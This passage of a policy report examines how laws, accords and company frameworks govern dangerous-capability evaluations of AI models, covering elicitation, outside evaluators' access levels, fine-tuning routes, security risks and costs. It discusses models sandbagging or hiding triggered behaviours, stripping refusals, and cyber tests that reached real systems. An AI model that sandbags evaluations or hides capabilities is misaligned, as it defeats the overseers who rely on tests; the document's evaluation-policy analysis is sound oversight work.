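On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to increase the supply of outside auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 creates a more demanding status, the "independent verification organization". Under the text given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028.

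To qualify under SB 813, an auditor must have demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods behind the assessment. Its application must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency could use that list to reject an applicant that relies on plain prompts and small budgets, but the bill doesn't require the agency to do so and doesn't mention elicitation.

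The law defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. California plans to designate organisations that know how to assess a model's risks, but the only audit it defines is a compliance audit. A designated organisation could presumably also do capability evaluations if a developer paid for them.

Under SB 813, developers do not have to hire an auditor. The bill expressly makes this voluntary, and failing to meet a standard set under it does not by itself create liability. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard can help the developer as relevant evidence, but it does not settle the case.

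An earlier version of the bill would have let private bodies certify models, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If the developer of a certified model were sued for injury or property damage, it would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the claimant would have had to rebut that presumption. A certificate based on poor elicitation could therefore have protected a developer whose model was more dangerous than the tests had shown. The enacted law avoids this problem because a claimant can argue that the audit was weak, but it also gives developers much less reason to commission one.

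The public will not soon learn how these organisations test. Each must report its standards and methods to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency takes until its 2028 deadline to publish the criteria, the first reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

### New York and the Illinois audits

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents promptly. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay that argues for changing the law, says the Act leaves outside involvement in assessing models "almost entirely to developer discretion". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise states that neither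 California nor New York requires independent audits.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, repeats much of the Californian approach. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the frameworks it requires must address risk assessment, third-party evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company, among other subjects. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that developers must summarise their assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer must also hire an independent third party to audit it every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

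Law firms describe the audit required by Illinois's law differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which could suggest that auditors will test the models. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute, which calls for "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on frameworks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* likewise describes an annual audit of whether the developer has substantially complied. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls for compliance.

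The statutory wording is the best guide, and it describes a compliance audit. Crowell & Moring's phrase is probably shorthand for the subjects a framework covers. Nothing in these accounts requires an auditor to run any capability evaluations.

An audit could still reveal poor elicitation in some cases. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that the developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. If a developer has promised in its framework to fine-tune a helpful-only model on each kind of dangerous task, the auditor can ask for the training records to check. The auditor might find that the developer skipped hacking tasks, or fine-tuned the public version of the model instead.

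If the framework promises only "suitable" methods, the auditor has much less to check and could truthfully report that Team A's developer had complied. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, and DLA Piper says the report must include recommendations, so a good auditor might use them to criticise weak tests. It is uncertain whether a recommendation can go beyond what the framework promises. The public gets only a "high-level summary" of the report, which need not describe how the testers elicited the model's capabilities.

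An auditor may also conclude that it cannot judge compliance without using the model. This is most likely when a framework commits the developer to a result, such as keeping a dangerous capability below a stated level. The auditor might then cite its right to "materials" to ask to test the model, but the developer could argue that the word means documents. The Illinois audits add to the Californian approach by having someone outside the company check its claims. However, Illinois will learn what the models can do from these audits only if the developers' own tests were good.

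### Federal arrangements without legal force

The federal government has relied on agreements with developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days and calls for a framework of standards. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that the White House had sent a draft of the framework to the leading companies for comment by late July. No draft was public at the end of that month, so outsiders could not tell whether it covered elicitation.

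Thirty days is enough for some useful work. AISI's first tier of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including the report, and METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish its elicitation procedure within a month. More extensive work is hard to fit into that time. The blue team in the auditing games spent 240 person-hours on five small models and still ran out of time to fine-tune one of them, Oak, on hacking tasks. If government testers first spend two weeks getting their scaffold to work with a new model, they may have only two weeks left for elicitation. Finding no dangerous capabilities in such a test is weak evidence of what a well-funded group could achieve over several months.

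"Voluntary" may overstate developers' freedom. Lau and colleagues mention a standoff between the administration and Anthropic in which the government placed export controls on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted them. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that one bill now before Congress, which would require approval before a model's release, would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A company that expects such treatment has good reason to cooperate. But informal pressure does not establish how well the company must test its models, and the government can change its demands without publishing a rule.

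On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers:

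1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the other layers.

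The first layer implies some testing of capabilities, but the Accord does not say how good the tests have to be. The third layer concerns the controls, and its text allows both ambitious and minimal evaluations. An evaluator asked whether a company's monitoring works could reasonably try to elicit more capability from a model than the company had, since monitoring that misses a dangerous ability does not work as intended. Another evaluator could just confirm that the company runs its tests on schedule. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who work in different ways. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which could eventually cover elicitation.

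The administration added dates in December. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on super intelligence, the "SI Force", set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for developers to hire external safety auditors. The source is a White House statement of 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes. CNA reports that each company agreed to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

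The deadline, announced on 3 December, gave the companies four weeks to hire an auditor. That is enough time to sign a contract but far too little for a thorough evaluation. The deadline also falls a month before the one for the minimum standards, so an auditor could start work before the company has decided which standards its controls should be checked against. The statement describes an agreement between the government and the companies, so a company that missed the deadline would break the agreement but not the law.

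### What five companies promise

The law contains little about elicitation, so much of the existing guidance comes from the companies' own frameworks. Five major developers have made noticeably different commitments.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is among the most specific company frameworks on elicitation. Its evaluations are meant to approximate what the adversary in each threat scenario could get out of the model. Testers use the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. They adapt their elicitation to the access outsiders will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. The framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

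Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took a similar approach in its 2025 versions. The company assumed that attackers might get past a model's refusals or steal its weights, so it promised to test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities. It also promised to consider what realistic attackers could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. At a minimum, testers would train the model to follow instructions, use tools and seldom refuse. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, so the 2025 versions no longer show what it has promised to do for a new model.

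The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aims to equip a model with scaffolds and other additions so that the tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with it. This is closer to matching expected use than to matching a particular misuse actor. The company also sets alert thresholds to warn it that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. These thresholds serve the same purpose as the safety margin in the earlier calculation, although the framework gives no general formula for their size.

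Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 says that, when preparing a model for testing, the company accounts for the tools and scaffolds a given threat actor might use. By contrast, the clearest criterion for misuse in xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is that the model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. This tests safeguards, so a company can pass with a highly capable model that refuses reliably. Passing would not show how capable the model would be if a thief trained the refusals away.

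In terms of the five standards, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta policies all aim to match the elicitation efforts of misuse actors. Only OpenAI's and Anthropic's make it reasonably clear that testers should remove refusals first. None of the five policies commits its company to a token budget, a number of attempts or an amount of fine-tuning. An auditor in Illinois could use OpenAI's wording to ask for evidence of a low refusal rate, but would have to decide for itself which scaffold was the best available.

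### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores also cover subjects such as governance and security, so Anthropic's first place does not by itself show that it had the best rules on elicitation. The study dates from 2025, so it does not cover Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

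The study also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. The companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
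| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes how companies define the level of risk they will accept and the thresholds that follow from it. SaferAI's researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas the methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development. If so, a law that required every company to match its best competitor would improve governance more than it improved thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. This limits what elicitation can achieve, because even an excellent test cannot trigger a safeguard if nobody has specified which results are too dangerous.

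SaferAI's researchers found that most of the policies use phrases such as "as appropriate" to leave important decisions open, including when to stop development. They also found revisions that had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They conclude that the frameworks may work better for a company's own risk management than for holding it to account from outside. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it use the frameworks to hold companies to account.

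The study graded written commitments, so low scores do not prove that the companies test badly. A company might do more or less than it promises. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before releasing the weights, as its framework said it should, but the simple scaffold in its hacking tests is hard to reconcile with its policy of using the best scaffolds available.

OpenAI did not specify in its GPT-5 report which elicitation methods it used for which tests, so readers cannot tell whether the hacking score came from a heavily tuned model or one with a better prompt. SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to disclose this, because the law calls for summaries of the assessments and their results. A compliance auditor with access to the unredacted records could find out, but the first audits in Illinois are not due until 2028.

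## The access an outside evaluator needs and the risks of giving it

An auditor can learn how hard a developer's testers tried by reading the developer's records. But to find out whether another team could elicit more capability from the model, an outside evaluator has to work with the model itself, usually on the developer's terms. An evaluator who can only use the public product cannot switch off its filters or train the model freely, however good their scaffold is.

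### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things an evaluator may receive: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send the model inputs and read its outputs. The developer may also supply a helpful-only version, show the model's written reasoning, and switch off the classifiers that filter dangerous requests and answers. Grey-box access adds limited use of the model's internals, including fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives evaluators full use of the internals. They can read and change the activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) and see the gradients, which show how a small change to each weight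 would affect the result. They can also write their own loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise.

Grey-box access can help even without any training. If the developer shares log-probabilities, evaluators can see how likely the model thought each token was, and add up the figures to get the chance of a whole answer:

log P(answer) = Σ log p(token i, given everything before it)

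If a model gives each token of a 20-token answer a 63% chance, the chance of the whole answer is 0.63²⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can calculate this in one pass, while one who can only sample answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. The log-probability method covers only one exact wording, so it suits a multiple-choice question much better than a laboratory plan. It is also hard to apply to a hacking run, where each step depends on what the server sends back.

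An evaluator may need information about the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. A developer can disclose each in more or less detail. In one 2025 evaluation, for example, OpenAI assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. That assurance has some value, but it doesn't show how hard OpenAI's testers had tried to elicit the model's capabilities. Full transcripts of those tests would let METR look for runs that failed for avoidable reasons.

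According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given one to three weeks are mostly limited to basic prompting and tools they already have. They usually lack the time to design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that went wrong.

A developer can partly make up for a short schedule by giving deeper access, such as log-probabilities, which reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. Extra documents help less, because the evaluator may not have time to read them. Information about the model also can't fully replace access to it. A developer can't document a hidden behaviour it doesn't know about, but an evaluator might find signs of it in the model's internals, even if the behaviour appears only after a secret trigger.

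### What each access level lets evaluators do

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The last column of the table matches the levels to the elicitation methods described earlier.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Elicitation it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only version, written reasoning and optional filters | System prompt, available tools, topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Prompts, repeated attempts, large token budgets, scaffolds, reading transcripts |
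| AL2 | Also unfiltered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling | Also tool configurations, run-time settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Also supervised fine-tuning on the evaluator's demonstrations |
| AL3 | Also full activations, gradients and logits (raw scores for each possible next token), and custom loss functions | Also the contents of the datasets, scaffold designs and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Also training methods of the evaluator's own design and changes to the model's internal activity |

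In the invented example of 40 hacking tasks, Team B could work at AL1, while Team C would need AL2. Reinforcement learning does not fit neatly into either AL2 or AL3. An evaluator who wants to reward the model for successful attacks needs either a custom loss function or an interface from the developer that accepts the evaluator's scoring program.

A higher level of access is not always more useful for elicitation. In the auditing games, fine-tuning exposed Cedar after the blue team had decided not to rely on its measurements of the models' internal activity. Better methods may make such measurements more valuable, but for now an evaluator who suspects sandbagging and has to choose should probably ask for fine-tuning access before access to activations.

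Evaluators should arguably get details of the developer's scaffold at a level below AL3. At AL1 they learn which tools and scaffolds the model will have, but they don't learn how the scaffold works until AL3. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much such details can matter. If evaluators have to match the model's expected use, the developer should at least let them run its scaffold, even if it keeps the source code secret.

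Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to three terms in the EU Code: AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They regard AL1 as the minimum acceptable under the Code, perhaps suitable for minor updates or models that pose little systemic risk. This seems to conflict with Appendix 3.2, under which a full risk assessment needs at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with fine-tuning given as an example. The developer's own staff could do the fine-tuning while outside evaluators have only AL1 access, but then nobody outside the company could check the part of the work most useful against sandbagging.

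The labels are not yet standard. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, borrows the three levels in its report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) but defines them differently. The report's AL3 includes the model's weights, which the AL3 table in Charnock and colleagues' paper does not list. It also puts the model's raw written reasoning at AL2 instead of AL1. A contract that promised "AL3 access" could therefore lead to a dispute about whether the evaluator gets the weights. A regulator would do better to list the permitted actions.

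### Four ways to let an outsider fine-tune a model

An evaluator can fine-tune a model without ever holding its weights. The main routes differ in what each side learns about the other.

| Route | What the developer can see | What the evaluator can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface run by the developer | Training examples and, unless it agrees not to look, test prompts | Outputs, and whatever training records the interface shows | Filters or fixed settings may limit the training |
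| Developer trains on the evaluator's data | Training examples and the whole training process | The finished model's outputs | Evaluator must trust the developer to train well |
| Work on site or in a secure enclave | On site, potentially everything; in an enclave, much less | As much of the internals as the rules allow | Slow to arrange, and enclaves may not suit the largest models |
| Copy of the weights | Only what the evaluator reports | Everything in the model | A leak is irreversible |

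With a fine-tuning interface, the evaluator uploads examples and the training runs on the developer's servers, so the weights never leave them. Several developers have sold fine-tuning to customers this way, so they already have much of the technology. But an evaluator needs a special version, because a public interface may reject the training examples about weapons or hacking that the evaluator wants to use. The evaluator also needs enough control over settings, such as the length of training, to avoid making the model worse.

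The simplest arrangement for a developer is to train the model itself on the evaluator's data, but this gives the evaluator the least assurance. If the score doesn't rise, the model may lack the ability, or the developer's staff may have trained it badly. An evaluator could check for bad training by adding a harmless task that the model is known to learn easily. If the model doesn't improve on that task either, the training probably went wrong.

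Both routes can expose the evaluator's own secrets. If a developer sees the test tasks, it could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next score would overstate that model's general ability. Evaluators can keep test tasks out of the training data they hand over, but the prompts still pass through the developer's machines when the test runs. A promise from the developer not to store or read them would help, but it would also limit the developer's ability to watch for misuse.

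*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) favors on-site work because the developer keeps full control over its weights and data. According to the paper, a system of cross-border on-site inspections is unfeasible for now because governments may fear espionage and no international body oversees AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear power. Voluntary visits are already possible. An embedded evaluator goes further, working inside the company with access close to an employee's.

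A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer's hardware that shields code and data even from the machine's operator. In principle, the evaluator's tests can be run on the developer's weights there without either side seeing the other's material. Tlaie and Farrell thought this the most promising technical way to protect both, but in March 2025 they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Charnock and colleagues, who include Tlaie, add that enclaves still need all parties online at the same time. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, would reveal even less but was far from ready for modern language models.

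Handing over the weights gives the evaluator the most freedom, but the weights can leak. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. For a closed model, having the weights helps elicitation little more than a good interface would, except by allowing white-box methods, which are still unproven. Handing them over makes more sense when the developer is about to publish them anyway.

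Unless evaluators hold the weights, they also need a way to confirm which model they have tested. Tlaie and Farrell suggest a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Someone the evaluator trusts would have to compute the hash from the weights on the server, then again from the released version. If the two hashes differed, the evaluator would know that the earlier score might be out of date. The difference would not necessarily mean deceit, because developers often keep training a model during the evaluation period.

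### The Code's terms and the access testers have had

Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code says that internal and external evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations and, where appropriate, activations and logits. They should also get relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and past test results, as the risk and the method require. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate amount of time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues sometimes call this a requirement, but the wording allows a developer to argue for less time.

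Twenty business days is enough for AISI's automated tests and perhaps for METR's elicitation procedure, but it would be tight for a team that also had to build a scaffold and fine-tune the model on several kinds of dangerous task.

Outside testers have often had much less time. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, Charnock and colleagues report about a week of access before release, a quarter of the Code's example. They found no leading developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

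Most of this access was also black-box. In earlier years, some companies had let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data or see log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and told them how the safeguards worked and where they were known to fail. This access was unusually deep, but it was mainly for testing the safeguards. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no outsider had carried out a white-box evaluation of a closed model.

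Their survey relies on public reports, so it may miss private arrangements, and it appeared in January 2026, so it does not cover models released later that year. For those models, the clearest public benchmark for the length of access is the American executive order of June 2026, which provides for voluntary government access of up to 30 days. If those are calendar days, they contain 20 to 22 business days, about the same as the Code's example. However, the order's figure is a maximum, while the Code's is a minimum for most cases.

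A developer has reason to resist a longer evaluation period, because each extra week may delay revenue or let a rival release first. Giving evaluators earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, would reduce the delay. Evaluators could build their scaffold and find bugs using those copies, then spend the final weeks on the version intended for release.

### Reporting scores with and without safeguards

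An evaluator who can switch off a model's safeguards can report its scores with and without them, and readers need both. Suppose two models each solve 2% of a set of dangerous biology tasks in their public versions, but without safeguards one solves 3% and the other 60%. The public scores alone would make the models look the same. The first model scores low mostly because it can't do the tasks. The second is safe only as long as its refusals and filters hold, and someone who stole the model and removed them would have a very capable assistant.

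The biology questions that gpt-oss always refused to answer in OpenAI's worst-case study are an example of such a gap. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who report only results with safeguards in place can make a system appear less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed those safeguards.

The score without safeguards should come from the strongest elicitation the evaluators carried out. If they only switch off the filters and use a plain prompt, both scores may be low, and the comparison will wrongly suggest that there is little for the safeguards to block. For the score with safeguards, the evaluators should try to get past them, since a few polite requests reveal little about what a determined user could achieve. Developers may reasonably keep the details of successful attacks private, but publishing the two scores would rarely help an attacker.

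### What can go wrong

A dishonest or careless evaluator can cause more harm with deeper access. Hurel and colleagues tried to map these risks through three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff from leading developers. They rated how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. Access to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, ranked as the most dangerous overall. They rated it high for tampering with the model, bypassing its safety controls, turning it to harmful uses and giving intruders lasting access. Ordinary querying was among the least dangerous types but still carried some risk, because someone could use the answers to train an imitation of the model.

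Charnock and colleagues are less worried, and think AL2, which includes unfiltered fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Much of the difference depends on which copy of the model the evaluator changes. Someone who could alter the version that customers use might plant a hidden behaviour that affected all of them. An evaluator who uses an interface to fine-tune a separate copy, which the developer later deletes, can't do that. The main remaining danger is that the evaluator misuses the altered copy or loses control of the account.

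The RUSI ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Many of the report's real-world examples involve customers, employees or criminals rather than evaluators, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in access rules that put security first. The risks may still be real, but the report doesn't show how often evaluators have caused harm.

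Theft of the weights would be the worst of these outcomes for misuse, because the developer could not undo it. It is also the easiest to guard against without limiting elicitation much, since evaluators can do most of their work through an interface, without holding the weights. Even then, a well-resourced state might break into the evaluator's systems and use its credentials, or try to infer details of the model from many carefully chosen queries.

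Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators may need some of them. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Training data and scaffold designs could help a competitor build a similar system. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. The risk is real for a company whose lead depends on a few unpublished methods, but it is a reason to limit evaluators' access to what they need for their tests, rather than to refuse it.

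An evaluator's access creates risks even if no trade secrets leak. A successful biology evaluation can produce dangerous instructions that the evaluator must then store, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model fine-tuned for hacking as a hacking tool. Better elicitation increases these risks because it makes both the model and the transcripts more useful to a criminal.

Tests can also reach real systems. In 2026, cyber evaluations of AI models affected outside organisations, and Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations for a time. Unlike a leak that mainly hurts the developer, such a test can harm people who had not agreed to take part. Suspending external evaluations removes outside evidence about hacking just when there is reason to worry about it. A rule should state that a developer can't treat the missing test as a low score.

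### Safeguards and their cost to the evaluation

Both the RUSI report and Tlaie and Farrell's paper propose layers of technical, organisational and legal protection. Some of these measures would also make the evaluation less accurate or less independent, so a regulator has to weigh the protection against these drawbacks. The drawbacks in the last column are inferences from how each measure works.

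| Risk | Proposed safeguards | Possible cost to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Enclaves, environments that block exports, limits on network traffic | Evaluator's usual tools may not work |
| Leaked trade secrets | Access only to what the test needs, activity logs, confidentiality agreements | Evaluator may miss useful details or be unable to publish |
| Dangerous outputs | Vetting of staff, secure storage, rapid disclosure to the developer | Fewer people can do the work |
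| Stolen or forgotten accounts | Hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically | Retesting requires new permission |
| Tests that reach real systems | Isolated test environments | Test may resemble real conditions less closely |

Limiting network traffic is one of the cheaper ways to protect a model's weights from theft. Suppose the weights fill 1 terabyte and the connection out of the test environment carries only 100 kilobytes a second. A thief would need about 116 days of undetected access to copy them, far longer than a four-week evaluation. The evaluator could still export a transcript of 50 million tokens, roughly 200 megabytes, in little more than half an hour.

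Differential privacy, which Tlaie and Farrell suggest, is less suited to capability evaluations. It adds random noise to results so that nobody can work backwards to sensitive data. This may be sensible for statistics about training data, but if a model's hacking score is 48% and the threshold is 50%, noise of a few points could change the decision.

Monitoring creates a conflict between security and independence. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review patterns in evaluators' queries, which could expose a thief trying to copy the model. The same review would show the developer what the evaluator was testing and how well the tests were going. One solution would be to give the logs to the developer's security staff but not to the people who train the model. The evaluator would still have to trust that separation or have someone independent check it.

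Confidentiality agreements raise a similar problem. They can stop an evaluator from publishing a dangerous recipe, but a developer could also use one to suppress an embarrassing score. Tlaie and Farrell say legal safeguards must not weaken whistleblower protections. Hurel and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours, and legally protecting good-faith research. A regulator could also give evaluators the right to report their full findings to the government, even if the public version leaves things out.

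The proposals are less thorough on tests that reach real systems. Hurel and colleagues' May 2026 report concentrates on people who exploit access or make mistakes, and mostly leaves out misbehaviour by the model itself. Tlaie and Farrell recommend sandboxes and isolated networks, but mainly to stop secrets from leaking. A cyber evaluation also has to prevent the model from affecting systems outside the test. That calls for independent checks of the test environment before a run begins, live monitoring, and an agreed way to stop the run and warn anyone affected. These duties should also apply to developers' internal tests, because those can harm outsiders too.

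### What Microsoft and Google objected to

The German parliament's lobby register, where companies disclose papers they send to the government, contains objections to earlier drafts of the EU Code. *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2026) lists two papers that Microsoft sent to the economics ministry in February and April 2025. *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (Lobbyregister, 2025) lists another from Google.

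The second draft of the Code would have had developers give outside evaluators, on request, "non-restrictive" access and enough time, engineering support and computing. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected that this went far beyond existing practice, in which companies gave selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It wanted the Code to recognise alternatives after release, such as outside research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults). Google argued in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* that mandatory third-party risk assessments could expose sensitive intellectual property and create bottlenecks.

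Microsoft's objection to the word "non-restrictive" was reasonable, because the word, read literally, leaves little room for the safeguards that even supporters of deeper access recommend. But the alternatives Microsoft offered are a poor substitute for capability evaluations. People who hunt for bugs in a released product can find ways round its safeguards, but they normally can't fine-tune a helpful-only version, and they start only after the model is available to everyone.

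In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft went further than its earlier requests. It proposed making outside assessment optional and allowing flexibility about methods instead of emphasizing white-box or grey-box access. It noted that a recital of the AI Act allows internal or external testing, and that few experts were available. Under this proposal, the Code would encourage outside assessment before release only if the model posed additional risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor. The expertise condition would exclude most of the important cases, because the largest developers generally have the most expertise. Those developers also have a commercial interest in a low score, which is a reason for outside testing that Microsoft's conditions don't address.

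The final Code, published in July 2025, made concessions on wording but kept outside evaluation as the normal rule, with exceptions. It calls for adequate access instead of "non-restrictive" access, makes access to activations and logits depend on what is appropriate, and tells developers to take security risks into account. Evaluation teams can still claim time, computing and engineering help. The public record does not establish which changes came from these papers, since many other groups commented on the drafts. In *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), the German digital industry association Bitkom found the text simpler and closer to the law than the first drafts, but still warned of difficult risk assessments and a heavy bureaucratic burden.

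Charnock et al. and Hurel et al. both complain that the Code does not explain what "appropriate" access means in practice. A developer can call a week of black-box testing appropriate, and the evaluator has no agreed list of requirements to cite in response. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations specifically proposes that evaluators should be able to fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune. This would cover models with public fine-tuning interfaces or open weights. It would not cover a closed model that might be sandbagging or that someone might steal, so the AI Office would have to ask for fine-tuning access to such a model on other grounds.

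## What well-elicited evaluations cost, and who has the expertise

An outside team with a helpful-only model, fine-tuning access and four full weeks still needs test tasks, computation and people who know how to use both. Running a model once through an existing benchmark may cost only a few hundred dollars, but a thorough evaluation of one dangerous capability could easily cost more than a million. Most of that would go on skilled labour, unless the runs are so long that running the model becomes the largest expense.

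### What each part costs

Model usage is the easiest cost to estimate, because some leaderboards record it. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for their 21,730 agent runs, an average of $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), using later data from the same leaderboard, puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800 in fees to the model's developer.

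Some evaluations cost far more than the average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single run of the GAIA benchmark on a frontier model can cost $2,829, before any discount for text the model has already processed. It also describes a $22,000 experiment in which the most expensive agent set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. Testers therefore can't estimate the cost of an evaluation from the model's prices alone.

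Building new tasks costs far more than running old ones. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for better capability evaluations. It expected to award between $200,000 and $5 million per project, over six months to two years. That range is a rough guide to the price of a test suite, because the call also covered research on how to evaluate models. For benchmarks, Open Philanthropy wanted tasks hard enough to take leading experts days or more. Someone has to write each task, solve it and check that the scoring works.

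Engineers who can do elicitation are expensive. METR's advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* gives a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a commentary hostile to METR, quotes $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist there who investigates cyber incidents.

Tests with human participants can cost as much as the engineering. Paying each of the 153 novices in the biology trial $500 a week for eight weeks would have cost $612,000, excluding laboratory costs. A human baseline, in which skilled people attempt the same tasks as the model, needs fewer participants, but their wages are much higher.

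A small organisation that wants to hold helpful-only models or dangerous biology transcripts has to employ security staff as well as researchers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models, and said it believed they had not reached sensitive information. According to Ottenheimer, the attackers used up roughly $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed.

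### An invented budget for one hacking evaluation

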